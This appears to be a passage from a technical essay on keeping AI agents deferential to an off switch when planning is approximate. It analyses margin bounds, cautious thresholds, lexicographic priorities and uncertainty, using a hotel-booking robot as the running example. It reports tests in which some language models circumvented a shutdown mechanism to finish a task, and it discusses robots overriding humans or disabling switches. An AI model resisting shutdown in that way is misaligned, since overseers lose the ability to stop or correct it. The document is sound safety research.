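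## Designs that keep deference when planning is inexact

In the plain off-switch game, the deference margin depends on what the robot believes, so it can become too small for an approximate planner to detect. Designers can add their own margin, either in the objective or in the rule the robot uses to compare its estimates. Some settings don't need an added margin, such as the class of assistance games that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* solves exactly by looking one step ahead.

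### Five weighted objectives

Nayebi gives explicit bounds for a robot that plans approximately. Robot and human play one round of an off-switch game in which each may have private information and the robot can also send messages. The robot maximises a weighted sum of five scores:

| Objective | Score | Weight in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for overriding or switching itself off | α₁ = 4 |
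| Keeping the switch usable | 0 if the robot leaves the switch as it was, down to −1 | α₂ = 3 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the robot says is true, otherwise −1 | α₃ = 2 |
| Low impact | 0 if there are no avoidable side effects, down to −1 | α₄ = 1 |
| The task | between −B and B | α₅ = 0.01 |

The first score directly rewards waiting, whatever the robot believes about the human's wishes. The proof compares the lowest total a robot can get if it waits with the highest it can get if it doesn't. With B = 1, a robot that waits but lies, causes the greatest possible side effects and gets the worst task result still scores 0.99, while a robot that overrides and does everything else perfectly scores −1.99. Waiting therefore scores at least 2.98 more than overriding.

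In general, there are three designed margins:

- for waiting: M₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- for telling the truth: M₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- for avoiding side effects: M₃ = |c_min|·α₄ − 2Bα₅

Here c_min is the smallest penalty the robot can get for a side effect. If all three margins are positive, a robot that plans exactly always waits, tells the truth and avoids side effects. The weight α₂ doesn't appear in any of the margins, because a robot that waits hasn't touched the switch.

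By the 2ε bound, a planner that estimates the total score to within 1.49 is sure to wait. That error is about 25% of the largest possible total, 6.01. The plain robot with μ = 4 and σ = 1 needed each value to be accurate to about one part in a million. If we divide hotel points by 100 to fit the task scale, the half point that the confident robot gains by asking Alice adds 0.00005 to its total, while the deference score adds 8.

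Nayebi's single-step theorem bounds the probability that the robot fails to wait, lies or causes an avoidable side effect:

Pr(failure) ≤ C × (control error + 4 × model error), where C = 1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + 1/M₃

The model error is the largest gap between the learned total score and the true one. If c_min is −0.5, the weights in the table give margins of 2.98, 2.98 and 0.48, so C is about 2.75. With a combined error of 0.02, the chance of failure is then at most about 5.5%, and most of that bound comes from the small third margin. The chance that the robot fails to wait is at most 0.02/2.98, or 0.7%.

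Designers could raise the third margin by rounding side effects up, as Nayebi suggests in the latest version of the paper (February 2026). If they count every side effect as −1, the margin rises to 0.98 and the overall limit falls to 3.4%. The robot would then treat a trivial side effect as seriously as a large one.

The theorem needs the model-error term only if designers measure control error by the learned scores, which the planner uses, and in that case twice the model error is enough. A more serious problem is that the theorem uses the largest error over all possible situations, while the abstract refers to mean-squared error. A learned score can be accurate on average but badly wrong in a rare situation, and the theorem guarantees nothing there unless the bound on the model error also covers that situation.

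In the one-round game, the deference score is easy to get right because the robot only has to distinguish three moves. A real system would have to identify which of its many possible actions leave a human in control.

### The conditions for many rounds

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds by changing one bad move into waiting and asking whether the total discounted reward rises. The change could affect everything that happens afterwards. To allow for the worst case, the theorem requires each margin to exceed

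2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)

where γ is the discount factor. This condition is much more restrictive than it looks. The third margin is smaller than α₄, because |c_min| is at most 1. The sum in brackets is larger than 4α₄, because the first three weights must each be larger than α₄. So the condition requires

α₄ > 8α₄·γ/(1 − γ)

which holds only if γ is below 1/9. At that value, all future rewards together count for at most an eighth as much as an equally large reward now, so the robot looks hardly more than one step ahead. If c_min is −0.5, γ must be below 1/17, and with the weights in the table it must be below about 0.023.

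For c_min = −1, the limit is 1/11, slightly lower than 1/9, because the first margin has to meet the same condition. The appendix gives a limit of 1/3, which designers would reach by raising α₄. But they would also have to raise the first three weights to keep them above α₄, and this increases the sum on the other side.

For larger γ, the appendix proposes clipping the rewards, which means limiting each round's reward to a fixed range, say −R to R. Clipping can't help much, because the margins come from the same rewards. The three margins can add up to at most 2R, so the smallest is at most 2R/3. It must also exceed 2Rγ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/4.

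Even when γ is small enough, the bound on failure weakens quickly with the number of rounds. It includes the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … (one term per round)

With γ below 1/9, this exceeds 7,000 for five rounds and 400 million for ten. A failure in a late round loses very little discounted reward, so a planner with a small control error can still fail often in late rounds.

The theorem's last part is meant to show that people are better off with the robot than if they had shut it down at once. Let B be the highest score the task can give, and let g be the lowest expected task score in any round without a failure. The permitted error has g − B as a factor, so the paper requires g to be at least B. But g can't be larger than B, so the permitted error is zero if they are equal and negative if g is smaller.

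This is a weakness of the bound and doesn't show that the design is harmful. The proof allows shutdown to be worth as much as B per round. If shutdown is worth 0, as in the original game, a simpler argument shows that people benefit as long as the chance of any failure during the run is below g/(B + g).

All of these limits follow from the theorem's definitions. The February 2026 version keeps the same conditions and states that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models. The one-round theorem is sound and useful, but the multi-round theorem gives almost no assurance about a robot that plans ahead.

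Testing a finished system can't fully replace such a guarantee. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, and proposes simulating the agent for a limited number of steps instead. But this test passes an agent if the estimated share of runs with a violation is below one quarter, so it would probably pass a robot that disables its switch in one run out of ten. A tester would need about 4,600 runs to have a 99% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs.

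### Waiting when waiting is harmful

With Nayebi's objectives, a robot's deference doesn't depend on uncertainty about what the human wants, so the robot still waits after it has learned everything it can about the human. It also doesn't need a well-calibrated prior, which Neth argues is as hard to specify as human preferences. And it waits in games with private information, where Garber and colleagues found that an AI playing optimally can override even a rational human.

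But a robot with a large designed margin waits for any human, however unreliable. If Alice's answers are wrong 10% of the time, asking is worth 36.4 points to the confident hotel robot and booking is worth 40. The plain robot would book, but one with a large margin asks and loses 3.6 points on average. Similarly, the self-driving car with such a margin would let the toddler switch it off.

Nayebi proves by example that a corrigible robot can do harm. In the example, the act is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The robot asks, gets permission and does the act. Switching itself off would have been better, but the deference score penalises that as much as overriding the human.

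To rule out such cases, Nayebi assumes that the human is *vigilant*, meaning that they shut the robot down whenever the act is worse than shutdown given the evidence they have. This assumption limits wrong approvals but not wrong vetoes, so a vigilant human could veto everything, which would make the robot harmless but useless.

The low weight on the task can also make an approximate planner less useful. In the example, the best and worst task results differ by only 0.02 in the total score. If Rob also chooses which hotel to propose, a control error of 0.02 allows him to propose the worst one every time. Alice would be safe because she would veto it, but she would not get a hotel.

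### A cautious rule for comparing estimates

A much smaller margin is enough if it only has to cover planning error. If the planner's estimate for each option is within ε of the exact value, the robot should override only when the estimate for overriding exceeds the estimate for deferring by more than 2ε.

Suppose each of the robot's value estimates is off by at most ε, and the robot overrides only when overriding appears better than deferring by more than 2ε. It then never overrides when deferring is at least as good under its belief, because its estimate for overriding is at most ε above the value of deferring and its estimate for deferring is at most ε below that value. With any lower threshold, some combination of errors within the bound would make the robot override when the two options are equally good.

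The rule can make the robot defer when overriding would be better. This happens only if the estimated advantage of overriding is 2ε or less, and the true advantage can exceed the estimate by at most 2ε. The robot therefore loses at most 4ε per decision, compared with at most 2ε if it picked the option with the highest estimate.

The table applies the rule to the confident hotel robot when Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer, with ε = 0.3. "Either" means the choice depends on the errors.

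| Chance that Alice answers wrongly | Booking's advantage over asking | Exact planner | Planner that picks the highest estimate | Cautious planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.5 | asks | either | asks |
| 1% | −0.09 | asks | either | asks |
| 2% | 0.32 | books | either | either |
| 3% | 0.73 | books | books | either |
| 10% | 3.6 | books | books | books |

If the human is rational, deferring is always at least as good as overriding, so the cautious robot never overrides, however small its margin. The robot with μ = 4 and σ = 1 would defer even with errors of 0.1 in each estimate, whereas an ordinary planner could override with errors of four millionths.

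The rule has the same effect as adding a small margin of 2ε in favor of deferring. Nayebi's margins have to outweigh everything the task could offer, so a robot built with them waits even for a toddler. The cautious robot still overrides when it calculates a large enough advantage. Whether that is desirable depends on how much the designers trust the robot's belief.

### Knowing the size of the error

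The rule protects the human only if ε is a correct bound. If the designers allowed only for sampling noise and rounding, they might set ε to 1. But the truncated search that stopped before the human's reply undervalued deferring by about 255 points, which made overriding look better by 10. That margin of 10 exceeds the threshold of 2, so the cautious robot would have overridden the human.

A longer planning horizon also raises the threshold. With errors of up to 0.01 per step and γ = 0.99, overriding must appear better than deferring by more than 2.

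Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, derives a similar conservative threshold for an agent that hands control to a mentor. The agent plans with a learned predictor in place of an exact Bayesian one, and the threshold ensures that it never skips a handover that the exact agent would have made. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most

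δ + √(c·η·ln 2 / 2)

Here η is the predictor's excess error, in bits, on its training distribution. The number c is a limit on how much more often the policy reaches a situation than the training policy did, and δ is the probability that the policy enters a situation where that limit fails. With η = 0.001, c = 10 and δ = 0, the value can be off by about 0.06.

This bound is informative about familiar behaviour, but much less so about overriding. If no training episode includes a disabled switch, a policy that disables it will certainly enter an uncovered situation, so δ is 1 and the bound allows any value. A cautious robot using this bound would never disable the switch, since no advantage could exceed the threshold. That seems right for a robot with no data on what happens after the switch is disabled.

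Suwandi also proves that the guarantee for a particular history weakens in proportion to how rare that history is. In a situation that occurs once in 1,000 episodes, the allowance for prediction error is 1,000 times larger, and the resulting limit on the value error is about 32 times larger. An off switch is likely to matter most in unusual situations, where these limits are weakest.

Designers may have only a statistical estimate of ε. If the bound holds with 99% probability, the cautious robot wrongly overrides at most 1% of the time. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) similarly limits wrong actions by groups of language models that decide whether to act or defer. Its limit adds separate terms for failed calibration, the error rate the designers accept, and information lost in representing the case. The guarantee assumes the designers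 have a valid bound on the bias in the system's reliability estimates, so they still need to know how wrong the system can be.

Even a correct ε doesn't cover errors in the robot's belief. Suppose the confident robot believes that Alice answers wrongly 10% of the time, when in fact she never does. It calculates that booking is better by 3.6 points, so it books with any ε below 0.9, although asking is actually better by half a point. One remedy is to have the robot consider a range of error rates and book without asking only when booking is better at every rate in the range. If it knows only that Alice's error rate is between 0% and 10%, it would ask, because asking is better at 0%.

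This makes the robot more deferential, but the range has to include the truth. Suwandi's bound covers errors from approximating Bayesian inference but not errors from a bad prior, because it compares the predictor with an exact reasoner that has the same prior.

### Using the same samples for both options

Designers can lower the threshold by reducing the error in the comparison between deferring and overriding. If the agent evaluates both options on the same sampled values of U, most of the errors cancel, as with sampled search. The threshold then only has to cover the error in the difference between the two estimates, which can be far smaller than 2ε.

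With 100 samples and a noisily rational Alice (β = 5), the confident robot needs a threshold of 2.33 standard errors to keep the chance of a wrong override to about 1%. That threshold is about 9.4 points with separate samples and about 0.36 with shared ones. With separate samples, the robot would usually keep asking Alice even if her answers made booking the better choice by several points, whereas it would lose little by being cautious with shared samples.

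Shared samples use no extra computation, so they are a sensible default for any planner that can choose its own samples. They don't remove errors caused by a wrong assumption built into every sample, such as the QMDP assumption that the robot will soon know U.

### Priorities that no task can outweigh

If an agent maximizes a weighted sum of rewards for doing its task and for deferring, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh any finite reward for deferring. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that designers should therefore give obeying a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task.

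The first design gives the robot a bonus G for doing what the human says about shutdown. G must be larger than anything the robot could gain on the task by disobeying. If hotels range from −10 to 90 points, a G of just over 100 is enough for one booking. But a robot that stays on for 1,000 bookings could gain up to 100,000 points, so G must grow with the number of tasks. An infinite G doesn't work either, because every obedient plan would then be worth infinity and the robot couldn't tell a good hotel from a bad one.

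One solution is a *lexicographic* utility, under which the robot compares plans by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are *non-Archimedean*, meaning that no number of small gains adds up to a large one. So no finite error in the task's value can outweigh obedience, even over an unlimited number of tasks.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this ranking in and learning only the task's value from people. If the training data leave out what the human had instructed, a robot that tries to learn both will always prefer whichever answer was more common, staying on or shutting down. They also cite tests in which some language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed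 to take precedence over other instructions, so putting an instruction there evidently doesn't make it a higher-ranked objective.

The ranking removes the effect of errors about the task, but it makes the robot extremely sensitive to errors about obedience. Two equally obedient plans may get scores that differ in the ninth decimal place, and the robot would then choose by that difference and ignore the task. A real difference that small has the same effect. Suppose booking a hotel uses a little of the battery that also powers the switch's receiver, making the switch one in a billion less likely to work. If the top rank is the probability of a working switch, the robot would never book anything.

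Benavoli and colleagues give a similar example about driving. Every car journey has some chance of killing someone, so a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive at all. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is fairly clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences, for example by keeping a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. They leave open how to implement the ranking in a real system.

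Learning algorithms with ranked objectives often allow some slack for this reason. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the robot keeps every action whose value on one objective is within a tolerance of the best, then chooses among them by the next objective.

Suppose that in one round the obedience scores of waiting and overriding differ by 2, as in Nayebi's first objective, and the robot estimates each score to within e. The slack must be at least 2e to avoid discarding equally obedient plans by mistake, and less than 2 − 2e to exclude overriding for certain. A slack value can meet both conditions if e is below one half. This limit on e doesn't depend on how much the task is worth, so the approach is much more robust than comparing values in the plain game.

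Slack is less safe when the robot compares plans with uncertain outcomes. If the slack is 0.1, a plan with up to a 5% chance of overriding loses at most 0.1 on the first objective, so the robot may choose it to do better on the task. The first objective then no longer has absolute priority. The robot may also be able to use the slack again at every step. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how two forms of slack, absolute and relative, can prevent an agent from reaching its goal.

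### The price of exaggerated uncertainty

A designer who wants a larger margin without changing the objective could make the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine this in a version of the game where the robot serves an unknown customer. The designer knows how preferences vary among customers, and the robot receives a noisy observation of what this customer wants. The designer can add uncertainty by programming the robot to treat the observation as noisier than it is.

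"The Off-Switch Game" found that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian belief. Making the robot more uncertain increases its incentive to defer, but beyond that point the robot produces less value. The loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The paper concludes that giving robots an incentive to accept oversight will probably get harder as their decisions become more complex.

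A calculation shows why the number of options matters. Suppose the hotels' values to Alice vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 20 points. Rob rates each hotel with errors that also have a standard deviation of 20. He proposes one hotel, and a rational Alice approves or vetoes it.

| Hotels to choose from | Average value if Rob uses the ratings | Average value if Rob treats the ratings as worthless |
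|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 22 | 8 |
| 100 | 36 | 8 |

Rob loses nothing by ignoring the rating if there is only one hotel, because Alice makes the decision. But if he has to choose one of 100 hotels to propose, ignoring their ratings loses more than three quarters of the value he could have provided, since Alice can only accept or reject his choice.

A designed margin avoids this loss. It makes Rob ask without changing what he believes about the hotels, so he can still propose the best one. But he loses value if Alice's answers are unreliable. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without sacrificing performance. The method has the AI predict the reward it would receive if it could prevent changes to its goal without penalty. An approximate system could get those predictions wrong too.
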